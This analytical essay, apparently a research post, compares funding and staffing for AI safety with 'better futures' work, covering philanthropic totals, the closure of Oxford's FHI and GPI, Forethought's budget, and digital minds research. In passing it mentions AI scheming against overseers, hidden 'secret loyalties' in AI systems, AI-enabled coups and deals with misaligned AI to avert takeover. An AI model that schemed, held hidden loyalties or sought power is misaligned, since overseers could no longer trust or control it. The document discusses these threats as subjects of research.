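The table counts some money twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety careers and now makes its own grants, listed in a separate row. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund granted about $2.8 million of the roughly $7 million that Manifund's platform handled in the first ten months of 2026. Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant round, draws on Tallinn, Moskovitz and other funds in the bulletin. Manifund judges that this double counting barely affects the overall picture, and removing the BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone rows entirely would cut the 2026 total by only $64 million, or less than 4%. Funders also pay for each other's running costs. For example, *Longview Philanthropy General Support* (2024) describes a $15.2 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

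Including money for other causes is a larger source of error. Macroscopic's figure of up to $100 million covers all its giving, including animal welfare and democracy. SFF's total is mostly for AI, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the recipients by their recent work and estimated that AI received $29.4 million, biosecurity $2.6 million, and other causes, such as fertility and longevity, about $2.3 million. A little of the money should count toward better futures research instead, since SFF recommended $103,000 for Forethought and Macroscopic funds work on AI welfare.

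The most serious weakness of the 2026 total is that much of it rests on plans. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis make up $650 million of the $852 million that does not come from Coefficient, and none of them has published grants adding up to its figure. A more cautious count would hold Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels and include only the $130 million that the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing and the $60 million that Astralis had already mobilized. This lowers the total to about $1.48 billion, or about $1.35 billion without the OpenAI Foundation. Even the lower total is more than twice the 2025 figure.

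The 2025 figure may be too low. The table has no entry that year for Astralis, which deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, probably some of it in 2025. It also omits the Future of Life Institute, which gave $7.1 million in 2025. Depending on what counts as AI safety, it may leave out a much larger sum. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years to reduce AI developers' influence over the technology. At $100 million a year, that coalition would match Astralis and Macroscopic, but its purpose is much wider than preventing catastrophe.

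Manifund's Trace database, which covers over 800 funders, records $3.5 billion of AI safety funding since 2007. The funders in the bulletin expect to give about half that much in 2026 alone. Manifund warns that some of the fund totals in Trace are guesses and that AI assigned most of the cause labels.

### How many people

The most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with about 600 in technical research and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated about 400 FTEs for 2022. For the 2025 count, the author used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on AI safety.

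The method overcounts some groups and undercounts others. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge is listed with 25, but someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. But a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at 18, while the list has 10. The same researcher said the method misses many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label, and expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting. The estimate is best read as the number of people at organisations known for AI safety. It too includes some better futures work, with eight people listed under Forethought.

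Dividing the money by the people suggests the researcher was right. About 245 of the people counted work for governments or AI companies, which leaves roughly 860 whom philanthropy might pay. The $566 million for 2025 comes to about $660,000 each, far more than a typical nonprofit salary. Some of the difference covers computing power and spending in later years, but a count that misses many people would also produce a gap like this.

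Funding has probably grown faster than staff since then. Headcount rose by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025. If it grew another 40% in 2026 while funding more than tripled, AI safety would have become about 3.3 times less neglected in money but only 1.4 times in labour. For someone deciding where to work, the field is less crowded than its budget suggests.

The people who approve the grants are even scarcer. By Manifund's estimates, the 13 funders together have about 140 full-time-equivalent staff working on AI safety, more than half of them at Coefficient. Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance team, wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that if Coefficient hires one person fewer, the money that person would have directed usually goes unspent for another year. One reader doubted this and named five organisations that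 could absorb an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap because it wants a wider range of donors, because its next project falls below Coefficient's bar, or because nobody has had time to investigate it.

If Muehlhauser is right, an extra dollar given to AI safety through a large funder may do little until somebody has time to grant it. A donor who already knows a good organisation can give to it directly. The shortage of grantmakers' time strengthens the case for moving money to a smaller field but weakens the case for moving an experienced grantmaker there.

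### Governments and companies

The headcount includes 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, together about 12% of the total. Manifund's totals don't include these bodies' budgets. Adding the whole budgets would overstate spending on AI safety, because these bodies also do work unrelated to catastrophe. The European AI Office, for example, enforces the EU's general law on AI.

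Jointly funded projects are hard to split by funder. The UK institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million, has money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and others, but nobody has published how much each gave. Adding all of it to the philanthropic total would count Schmidt's part twice.

Much less is known about AI companies. The headcount includes outside estimates of 40 people at Google DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic, 25 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The companies do not publish comparable budgets for safety research, and even an insider might struggle to produce one. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so the cost could be counted as either safety research or product development. Computing power adds to the problem, because a small safety team using a large share of a company's chips could cost more than a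 big nonprofit.

How much companies appear to commit to AI safety depends on how it is defined. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), OpenAI will provide AI tools, training and technical help to protect essential services, starting in the United States. Counting that $1 billion as AI safety would raise the 2026 total by more than half. The pledge may well prevent serious harm, but defending a hospital from hackers is different from keeping an AI system under human control. NVIDIA has committed computing power to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, which is closer to AI safety. It values this commitment at $250 million over five years. Direct grants from companies have been much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports just over $10 million for a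 fund that leading developers and philanthropists set up in 2023.

### Compared with spending on capabilities

AI safety is still very small compared with the effort to make AI more powerful. Longterm Wiki reports that investors put $202.3 billion into AI startups in 2025, 75% more than the year before. About 40% of it, or $81 billion, went to companies that build large general-purpose models. That $81 billion is roughly 140 times the philanthropic total for AI safety in the same year.

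The comparison is loose because investment is money raised, which a company may spend over several years, and the $81 billion leaves out what Google and Meta spend from their own revenue. Some of the investment also pays for safety teams. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* gives a much more extreme ratio of 1 to 10,000 or worse, which is not credible for 2025 because it would require at least $5.7 trillion of spending on capabilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million US job postings for AI development between 2010 and early 2026. One person may fill several of those jobs, and some postings go unfilled, but the AI development workforce is clearly far larger than the 1,100 people in AI safety.

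Neglectedness depends only on how much AI safety itself receives, so ratios like these don't show that AI safety is neglected, though people often cite them for this. They are a good reason to worry that safety research will fall behind, which affects how likely a catastrophe is and therefore the scale of the problem. A donor choosing between AI safety and better futures work needs the ratio between those two fields. AI safety could be 140 times smaller than AI development and still be many times larger than better futures work.

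MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. If survival work consisted only of the AI safety work in Manifund's table, their guess would imply that better futures work had roughly $6 million to $57 million in funding and 11 to 110 people in 2025. It would need $19 million to $185 million in 2026 to keep the funding ratio in the same range. Survival work also includes preventing pandemics and nuclear war, so all of these figures should be somewhat higher.

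## The closure of two Oxford institutes

Two institutes at the University of Oxford used to pay academics to study humanity's long-run future, including how good it might be. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in April 2024 and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in July 2025. The closures are only limited evidence that better futures work is neglected, because both institutes also studied extinction and AI risk, and an institute can close while donors still want to pay for its research.

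### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from the technology entrepreneur James Martin that was meant to last three years. Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers, recounts its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. FHI began with Bostrom and three salaried researchers, who worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. By about 2010 they had decided that enhancement would probably matter less in the coming years than AI and global catastrophes, and most of them moved to other topics. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) grew out of the AI chapter of a planned book on existential risk. A programme on AI governance, launched in 2017, became the institute's largest team. Just before the COVID-19 pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors.

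FHI was short of money for its first decade. Between 2005 and 2016 the Oxford Martin School, the reinsurer Amlin and private donors gave it about £4.4 million, and researchers sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, together more than three times the earlier total. The donation behind the 2018 grant was the largest that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had ever received. FHI left a large part of that grant unspent.

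FHI could not spend the money because it could not hire. In 2020 the faculty froze its recruitment and fundraising. The freeze was eased only occasionally, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history based on interviews with former staff. By June 2022 FHI's headcount was back to its 2017 level. FHI also had to pass up new money. Early in the pandemic, a philanthropic funder offered to pay to expand a COVID-19 forecasting project led by the researcher Jan Kulveit. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have paid for outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened.

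Both sides had complaints. FHI staff once counted 308 emails between the approval of a small grant and the money reaching their account. The faculty was housing an institute that had outgrown it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. FHI staff travelled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying the monthly charges on a guest's SIM card. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did the institute serious harm. Sandberg, an insider, blames "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy, but also admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics.

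In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The university has not publicly given a specific reason. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. In a statement to the student newspaper Cherwell, the university called the decision difficult. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. He had also asked whether the closure was connected to a racist email he sent in 1996, which the university had investigated in 2023, and he says it told him there was no connection.

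This evidence suggests that the cause was an administrative conflict rather than a shortage of money. Extra funding for FHI after 2020 would have achieved very little, however neglected its research topics were.

From 2017, FHI said on its website that it explored how to ensure "a long flourishing future", but most of its work seems to have been about survival. Sandberg spends about 32 pages on FHI's findings. Thirteen cover existential risk, biological risk, AI safety and AI governance. Only three are directly about better futures. They cover what a spacefaring civilisation could achieve, how people might find meaning once their practical problems are solved, and digital minds, which are AI systems or other computer-based beings whose experiences or interests might matter morally. Another seven cover ethics, human enhancement, longtermism and macrostrategy, which is research on the large-scale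 developments that most affect the long-run future. The better futures share is about 10% if none of these seven pages count and about 30% if they all do, equivalent to 4 to 12 of the 40 staff at FHI's peak.

Page counts are a crude measure, especially in a report full of photographs. The share of staff time was probably near the bottom of the range, since the AI governance team was the largest and FHI started its digital minds programme only in its last few years. But some of the governance work concerned the quality of the future, such as the "windfall clause", a proposal for AI companies to share very large profits with the rest of humanity.

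### The Global Priorities Institute

In the discussion *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024*, the pseudonymous writer gwern called the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) probably the closest thing to FHI left in Oxford. GPI was a more conventional academic institute than FHI. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its founding director, and the economist Eva Vivalt took over on leave from the University of Toronto. Its staff worked in philosophy, economics and psychology on questions that matter to people trying to do as much good as possible. According to the institute's *History of GPI*, it also ran 20 academic workshops and trained young economists, who went on to places such as Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics.

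Open Philanthropy supported GPI at least three times. Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* reproduces the funder's description of the first grant, £2.41 million (about $3.1 million) over five years. After further support in February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants for operating costs, together worth £2.395 million (also about $3.1 million). The total was about $6.2 million, not counting the February 2023 money. The funder classed the later grants as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, so GPI's research on how good the future might be was competing for money in a budget meant mainly for helping humanity survive.

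GPI closed at the end of July 2025, and neither the institute nor the university has published a reason. The known grants don't show whether it ran short of money. There is also no evidence that GPI had the trouble with the faculty that FHI had. Before GPI closed, Ough cited it as a comparable institute that had survived the same bureaucracy. GPI wrote on its farewell page that its research agendas still contain many areas with substantial room for more research.

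That page also lists about 160 papers by GPI's staff, its affiliates and outside contributors to its working paper series. Fifteen are about digital minds, including arguments against creating AI systems that willingly serve people, and surveys of whether the public and AI researchers think AI systems could have experiences. Three more are about how political institutions, inequality or the freedom of future people bear on the long term. These 18 papers, about 11% of the total, are fairly clearly better futures work. Seventeen papers appear under headings for AI risk and for existential and catastrophic risk.

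The largest group, 40 papers on longtermism, extinction and population ethics, is harder to classify. Population ethics is the study of how to compare futures containing different people or different numbers of people, so it helps someone judge both what a good future would be and how bad extinction would be. Including all 40, plus six papers on consciousness and welfare, brings the better futures share to 40%. Including half of them brings it to about 25%, which seems a fair guess. Much of the rest is decision theory, technical work in economics or research on how policymakers use evidence, and does not clearly belong to either side.

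Shortly before it closed, GPI was moving towards digital minds, a central better futures topic. All 15 papers on digital minds date from 2024 or later, or were still awaiting publication when GPI closed. Each had at least one GPI staff author. Six staff members contributed to these papers, out of roughly 25 people whom the page lists as staff at some point in the institute's seven years.

### Two smaller endings

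The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which MacAskill founded in 2018, shut down in 2024 for reasons that are not public. It was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, worked closely with GPI, and is separate from the present-day nonprofit Forethought. The EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* lists its three research areas as of 2022: longtermism, reducing the risk of global catastrophe, and affecting the very long run. The last is close to better futures work, but there is no public breakdown of staff or spending by area.

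Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team also ended, in the second half of 2025. It ended because its members left for other jobs. Some accounts describe it as merging into another team, which seems to be a confusion with the funder's Cause Prioritization team for global catastrophic risks. Managers wound down Cause Prioritization because they thought it was not on track to answer their most important strategic questions, and most of its members seem to have moved to other parts of the organisation. Its former head explained what happened to both teams in a reply to Ozzie, an EA Forum user. The funder's work on catastrophic risks now has little capacity for pure research, although its grantmakers still do some as part of their jobs.

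The loss of the Worldview Investigations team did little direct harm to better futures work, because its best-known member, Joe Carlsmith, had worked mostly on survival. *Joe Carlsmith*, his Open Philanthropy staff profile, lists AI scheming (AI systems secretly working against the people in charge of them), the existential risk from power-seeking AI, and the brain's computing capacity among his topics. His next job was closer to better futures work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

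### Where the people and the topics went

Most of FHI's work on survival continued elsewhere. The AI governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent organisation. Its move accounts for part of the fall in FHI's headcount. Ough found that other researchers also went on to similar work. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that tries to build safe AI, and Toby Ord went to work on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. Jan Leike, who had left much earlier, led alignment research at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. Max Daniel, who was in the first group of trainees in FHI's Research Scholars Programme, became chief of staff at Coefficient Giving.

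Fewer people continued working on better futures. Anders Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research and was finishing a book on the physical limits of what civilisations can achieve. Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, about life after AI has gone well, a few weeks before FHI closed. He told Ough that when he wrote *Superintelligence*, explaining the dangers had seemed more urgent than describing the benefits in detail, and that it now seemed time to describe them.

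Research on digital minds was more precarious, because FHI and GPI, the two Oxford institutes that hosted it, closed within about 15 months of each other. They had offices in the same building, and some of the work passed from FHI to GPI. Patrick Butlin, the lead author of a 2023 paper on AI consciousness that Sandberg counts among FHI's achievements, later worked at GPI. Research on the subject continues elsewhere, including at the nonprofit Rethink Priorities. It reported that in 2025 its Worldview Investigations team, which has no connection to Open Philanthropy's, built a model for assessing whether AI systems might be conscious and estimated how many digital minds could exist by 2050.

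MacAskill and Trammell, who estimated how neglected flourishing is, also had links to GPI. The institute's publication list marks MacAskill as staff and Trammell as an affiliate, and it includes the Shulman and Thornley paper they cite.

### A new grant to Oxford

Four months before GPI closed, Open Philanthropy made another large grant to the university. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* records £4.25 million, or about $5.4 million, over four years from March 2025. The grant funds a new programme in technical AI governance and supports graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics whose technical analysis could help people govern AI. The programme belongs to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which grew out of the same Martin donation that first funded FHI.

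The new programme will receive about £1.06 million a year. GPI's first grant from the same funder was about £480,000 a year in general support for the whole institute. The new grant shows that the funder was still willing to pay for academic posts at Oxford, and that the university could still accept the money, when the subject was the risks of advanced AI. AI governance at Oxford isn't necessarily twice as well funded as GPI was, because GPI had other money and prices rose between the two grants. There is no evidence that the funder or the university took money from GPI to pay for the new programme.

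### What the closures imply about neglect

A current count of people working on better futures already excludes the posts lost in the closures, so a donor who uses that count and also treats the closures as a further reason to give would count the same loss twice. The closures matter more for forecasts of future work. If universities are unlikely to replace these posts, better futures work will receive less labour before the important decisions are made than its current size suggests.

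Losing even a few people shrinks a field this small by a large proportion. If all six GPI researchers who wrote about digital minds had worked on the subject full-time and then stopped, the field would have lost six FTEs out of the 11 to 110 people that MacAskill and Trammell's guess implies for 2025. AI safety, at its recent rate of growth, was gaining about six every week. But six is an upper limit on the loss, because these researchers also wrote about other things and some may have continued to work on digital minds elsewhere.

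A researcher who moves to a nonprofit or an AI company is still in the field and may get more done there. FHI's experience suggests that universities can be poor places for this kind of work. But the jobs are not equivalent. The Global Priorities Institute said it favoured projects that ordinary academic research was unlikely to produce. It also employed people who argued against its funders' priorities. David Thorstad, now at Vanderbilt University, wrote papers there challenging the astronomical value that longtermists attach to reducing existential risk and the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. An AI company has little reason to fund such papers, and a nonprofit whose donors accept the case for better futures work may not have much more reason to do so.

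The clearest case of researchers abandoning a topic in favour of survival came long before the closures, around 2010, when FHI's staff gave up most of their work on human enhancement. The institute was short of money at the time but free to choose its direction. They stopped partly because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and partly because they judged AI and existential risk to be more urgent. Some of the neglect of better futures work may therefore come from people who knew the subject well and decided that something else mattered more. But they made that judgement before modern AI systems existed, and it concerned enhancement rather than digital minds, which FHI and GPI were both taking up when they closed.

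## Forethought: what one organisation for better futures costs

Forethought comes closest to replacing the closed Oxford institutes. On its *Donate* page, it names both institutes and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team as its inspiration. Its published budget gives a rough price for better futures work, although a good part of Forethought's work is on survival.

MacAskill founded Forethought in mid-2024 with Max Dalton, who had led the Centre for Effective Altruism; Tom Davidson, who had written reports on AI timelines at Open Philanthropy; and Amrit Sidhu-Brar, who runs Forethought's operations. They reused the legal and administrative structure of the older Forethought Foundation but not its programmes.

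The founders announced Forethought in March 2025, together with a paper arguing that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They wanted to prepare for the problems this would bring, such as automated armies and the rights of digital minds, and to work out how to reach a near-best future rather than merely avoid catastrophe. They intended to stay small. Two wealthy donors had funded the team until about March 2026, and the founders hoped to raise another $1–2 million. One reader asked why they did not name the donors, given how common conflicts of interest are in AI.

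### The budget and the team

Within a year the plans had grown. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a baseline budget for 2026 of $4.1 million for 12.93 FTE, and an expansion budget of $5.1 million for 16.02 FTE. Either way, one full-time post costs about $320,000 a year. Forethought's *(Senior) Research Fellow* advertisement offered UK salaries of £80,000–£105,000 for research fellows and £130,000–£150,000 for senior ones, or roughly $108,000 to $203,000 overall. Salaries therefore account for between a third and two-thirds of the cost of a post. The rest has to cover benefits, offices in Oxford and Berkeley, events and other running costs.

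Forethought already had enough money to cover its baseline budget until mid-December 2026. Another $2.4 million would have extended that to June 2027, and $3.9 million would have paid for the expansion over the same period. About $1 million of the $3.9 million was for the extra posts in 2026, and the rest would have funded the larger team until June 2027.

Forethought reported raising $5.2 million from private donors and institutions over the previous 12 months in its Manifund application, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems* (about December 2025). Most of that probably arrived before the fundraiser and was already part of the runway, so it does not show how much of the $3.9 million came in. The donation page still refers readers to the 2025 fundraiser for plans and budget, and gives no newer target.

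The size of the team is better evidence. Forethought's *Operations Associate / Manager*, a job advertisement from summer 2026, put the staff at 15. By November Forethought's *About us* page listed 14, nine of them researchers. That is between the two budgeted sizes, so Forethought seems to have raised at least part of the money for expansion, although headcount is not the same as FTE. Forethought was also offering a permanent contract four months before its baseline runway would have ended, which would be odd if it expected to run out of money.

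Forethought's hires do not always make the field bigger. One research fellow came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that works mainly on s-risks. She had been its interim research director, according to Forethought's *Mia Taylor* profile. If s-risk work counts as better futures work, her move did not increase the number of people in the field. The staff list also leaves out some of the labour, because Forethought publishes research by people who are not on it, including Cotton-Barratt.

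### Which of its research counts

Forethought named five research topics for 2026 in its fundraiser. The table sorts them by the earlier definitions of survival work and better futures work, and adds a sixth topic that makes up much of Forethought's published research.

| Topic | What the work involves | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up to the *Better Futures* essays | Whether liberal democracy is enough for a near-best future, how much moral diversity matters, and when to leave decisions to later generations | Better futures |
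| Space governance | Strategy and policy for activity and resources beyond Earth | Mostly better futures |
| AI character | How models should reason about ethics and respond to people seeking power | Both |
| AI-enabled coups | How a small group could seize power using AI, and how to stop it | Mostly better futures by definition, close to AI safety in practice |
| Deals with AI systems | When offering something to a misaligned AI could make a takeover less likely | Survival |
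| The speed of AI progress | Whether AI that automates AI research would cause runaway progress | Background to both |

Work on preventing coups is the hardest to classify as either better futures or AI safety. A coup could leave everyone alive under a regime that lasts for centuries. Under MacAskill and Trammell's definition, that would be a failure to survive only if it locked in a future worth almost nothing, and many dictatorships would presumably leave more than that. But the practical work looks like AI safety. Forethought is helping researchers find ways to detect "secret loyalties", hidden dispositions in AI systems to serve one person or group, and is pressing AI companies to include this threat in their security plans. Someone who cared only about AI systems obeying the right people could fund this work without caring how good the future will be.

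Space is also hard to assign to one side. In a November 2026 podcast, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed whether SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity and whether dominance in space could undermine nuclear deterrence. The second question concerns survival because it bears on the risk of nuclear war.

Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter published that podcast in the same fortnight as three essays. James Tillman examined AI models that keep improving when they get far more computing power per task than they used in training, which makes dangerous abilities harder to test for. Cotton-Barratt distinguished several kinds of alignment research that AI might take over. The third essay, on whether AI could compress thousands of years of moral reflection into months, was clearly research on better futures. According to the essay,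 AI might teach people facts that quickly, but people change their values by living through the process, so anyone who skips it is in effect handing the future to someone with values they do not share.

So one of these four pieces is clearly better futures work, and four of the five topics in the fundraiser are at least partly about better futures. If spending were proportional to the number of pieces or topics, which is a crude assumption, between a quarter and four-fifths of Forethought's spending would count as better futures work. That is $1 million to $4 million a year, or 4 to 12 of its 15 staff.

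People in AI safety already count Forethought as part of their field. The 2025 headcount of the field includes it, and Forethought's job advertisement describes the role as experience in a "core AI safety organisation". Ethan Perez, a safety researcher, wrote in support of the Manifund application that Forethought's work was among the biggest influences on his research. If he is typical, some of the benefit of funding Forethought goes to survival, even when the donor meant to support flourishing.

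### Why larger funders did not fill the gap

In late 2025 Forethought's director, Dalton, appealed for donations in *Forethought has room for more funding*. He expected to find more people worth hiring than he could afford. He said larger funders had not filled this funding gap because the work is unusual. Forethought raises most of its money from private donors who closely share its outlook, and they do not give enough to fill the gap easily. He added that some donors had not yet heard the latest plans and might give more.

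Both Longview and Coefficient Giving had evaluated Forethought and recommended it to donors. A reader asked why Coefficient had not funded Forethought through Good Ventures, Coefficient's main source of money. Dalton replied that Coefficient was still keen to recommend Forethought, but had recently confirmed that Forethought did not fit Good Ventures' preferences at the time. He could not speak for Good Ventures about its reasons.

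Forethought therefore could not get funding from the largest pool of AI safety money, even though the advisers who distribute it thought well of the organisation. Donors who do not share Good Ventures' preferences may see this as an opportunity. But Dalton did not give Good Ventures' reasons, and other donors might agree with them.

The gap was also not urgent. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who recommends grants for Manifund, supported Forethought after hearing from grantmakers that large donors were unlikely to fill its gap. He wrote on Forethought's Manifund page that it had enough runway for his grant to be a marginal help, making fast growth more comfortable. He added that he had not engaged much with its research himself, and he relied instead on the opinion of people he respected. Several of the endorsements on the donation page also come from people in the same small network,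 including a Longview officer and Joe Carlsmith, formerly of Open Philanthropy. The endorsements show that informed people rate the work highly, but they are less independent of one another than reviews from strangers would be.

The sharpest criticism on the Manifund page came from a commenter called Serhat. He objected to the uncertainty in one of Forethought's best-known papers, which models whether automated AI research would lead to runaway progress. The answer depends on how much software improves for each increase in research effort. The model predicts runaway progress only if that quantity is above 1, and the paper's estimate for computer vision ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Serhat also objected that the paper on coups describes plausible threats without evidence of how likely they are, and that citations and podcast views do not show that anyone is safer. He asked what result would prove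 the research was working, and what finding would make Forethought conclude that a major part of its agenda was wrong.

The complaint about computer vision concerns a forecast about AI and has little bearing on better futures work. The question about results is harder to answer. Forethought has some evidence of influence. It advises staff at AI companies, and 80,000 Hours told it that Forethought's research was one of the main influences on a new ranking of problems. But nobody will be able to observe F for a very long time, so there is no equivalent of a fall in blood lead levels. Dalton called Forethought a "high variance bet" and doubted that anyone could produce a useful rough calculation of its value. Under *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, a colleague conceded that the organisation might not find a way to turn its papers into action.

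Forethought accepts money from employees of the AI companies it advises, and its operations director says it monitors their share of its funding. A large gift from one of those employees would ease the funding shortage, but it could also make Forethought's research on how a company might seize power look less independent.

### Dividing one budget into the other

AI safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. That is 363 times Forethought's annual budget if it expands and 451 times its baseline budget. With the more cautious total of $1.48 billion, the ratios are about 290 and 360.

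The AI safety total includes some multi-year grants, whereas Forethought's budget covers one year, so the 2025 figures are more comparable. Funders gave AI safety about $566 million that year, about 109 times the $5.2 million Forethought raised over roughly the same period. The staffing ratio is similar if the AI safety workforce has grown by 40% since the 2025 count. It would now have about 1,540 FTEs, or roughly 100 for every member of Forethought's staff.

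A ratio in the hundreds compares a whole field with one organisation, so it doesn't confirm MacAskill and Trammell's guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected, or show that the gap is even larger. Dividing AI safety's total by the budget of any 15-person alignment nonprofit would give a similar ratio, and that wouldn't show that alignment is neglected. Measuring the gap between the fields requires a better futures total that includes everyone doing that work and excludes Forethought's work on survival.

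Counting only a quarter of the expansion budget would raise the ratio from 363 to about 1,450, while counting other organisations would lower it, possibly by much more. If all of Forethought's larger budget counted, the ratio would be 100 if everyone else working on better futures spent about $13 million in 2026, and 10 if they spent about $180 million. We can't tell from Forethought's accounts whether 100 or 10 is closer, because that depends on how much research on digital minds, concentrated power and AI character belongs in the total.

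An extra $1 million would pay for about three more people at Forethought, increasing its staff by about a fifth, whereas it would add about 0.05% to AI safety's expected funding for 2026. Whether three more researchers would achieve much depends on finding three good ones. The founders initially planned to hire only from a handful of people with the best records in the subject. Forethought may eventually find another use for money, since its 2026 job advertisement raises the possibility of spending radically more on computing power so that AI can do some of the research.

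### How people enter the field

Until recently a person who wanted to do this work had few places to learn it. In June 2026 Lili, Kambar and Dennis (2026), in *AIS Collab is Piloting an AGI Preparedness Course*, announced the Better Futures Fellowship, a free online programme for people deciding whether to make better futures work their focus. They described the field as a handful of researchers and said the fellowship existed to enlarge it. (A different programme with the same name, advertised in *Apply to the Better Futures Fellowship*, covers culture, desire and emerging technology.)

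The pilot ran from 31 August to 1 November, in groups of about four to eight. According to *Applications open better futures fellowship summer 2026* (2026), fellows would spend about five hours a week on discussion for five weeks, then five to ten hours a week on a project for four weeks, or 45 to 65 hours in total. The organisers drew the course from Forethought's research, and Forethought staff gave feedback. In the first week, fellows test the calculation that makes Flourishing 36 times larger in scale, and write down their strongest objection to the whole idea. In the second, they sort problems by whether people can safely leave them until later. They then study what a good future would be, who might end up controlling advanced AI, and AI character. Every fellow finishes by producing a public piece of research or field-building.

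The organisers were mainly looking for people already in AI safety, or considering it, who might switch to better futures work because it is more neglected. They turned away beginners and ran the fellowship through AI Safety Collab, an existing programme of AI safety courses. People can also enter the field through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its *Forethought* stream pairs each participant with a Forethought mentor for weekly meetings, on topics ranging from better futures to takeoff speeds (how fast AI would advance once it reached human level).

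So better futures work is drawing people from AI safety. The loss to AI safety is small, since one person leaving would cut its 2025 workforce by less than 0.1%. The same person would add 1% to 9% to a better futures field of 11 to 110 people, the size that MacAskill and Trammell's guess implies for that year.

Jobs may be scarcer than recruits. Forethought expected to hire at least three researchers from its late-2025 round, so one full group of fellows could outnumber a year's openings there. It planned to pilot an incubation programme in late 2026 to find people to start projects based on its research and help them do so.

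## Digital minds, concentrated power and AI character: what else could count

Several fields besides Forethought's research affect how good the future will be. Each has its own researchers and donors, many of whom would not call what they do better futures work. Expected AI safety funding for 2026 is between about 30 and almost 2,000 times larger than better futures funding, depending on which of these fields a donor counts as better futures work.

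### Digital minds

Shiller (2025) suggested in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by 2050, though the estimate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Cambridge Digital Minds, a research group at the University of Cambridge, raises the possibility in its *Inter-AI Morality Prize* that digital minds could one day outnumber all other beings whose welfare matters. If so, the future could go badly for most of those living in it even if humanity survives.

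Some research on digital minds also bears on survival. In its 2026 *Request for Proposals* on digital minds, the funder Longview Philanthropy worried that too much sympathy for AI models could block steps to reduce the risks from them. It favoured applicants who understood how digital minds and catastrophic risk interact. It also invited experiments on trade with AI systems, which resemble Forethought's research on deals with misaligned ones. But most of the topics it listed, such as what legal position AI systems should have, matter mainly if humanity avoids catastrophe, so I count the whole field as better futures work.

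Researchers have barely started on some of the central questions about digital minds. zdgroff (2026) wrote in *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* that whether an AI could experience something as good or bad gets much less attention than whether it is conscious. A conscious system that felt nothing as good or bad, and wanted nothing, might have no welfare to protect, so how much the subject matters could depend on the less studied question.

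A year earlier, zdgroff (2025) estimated in *Digital sentience funding opportunities* that only a few dozen people were working full-time on digital minds. Longview Philanthropy still considers the shortage of people the main bottleneck. It also thinks research on which features go with sentience, and whether AI systems have them, should be at least ten times larger.

The best-known specialist nonprofit is Eleos AI. In *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, Birnbaum (2026) described attending its conference on AI consciousness and welfare. According to *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the year, Eleos also hired people from OpenAI and the University of Oxford and held a workshop for about 30 of the field's main thinkers. If only "a few dozen" people work in the field full-time, that workshop could have included a large share of them.

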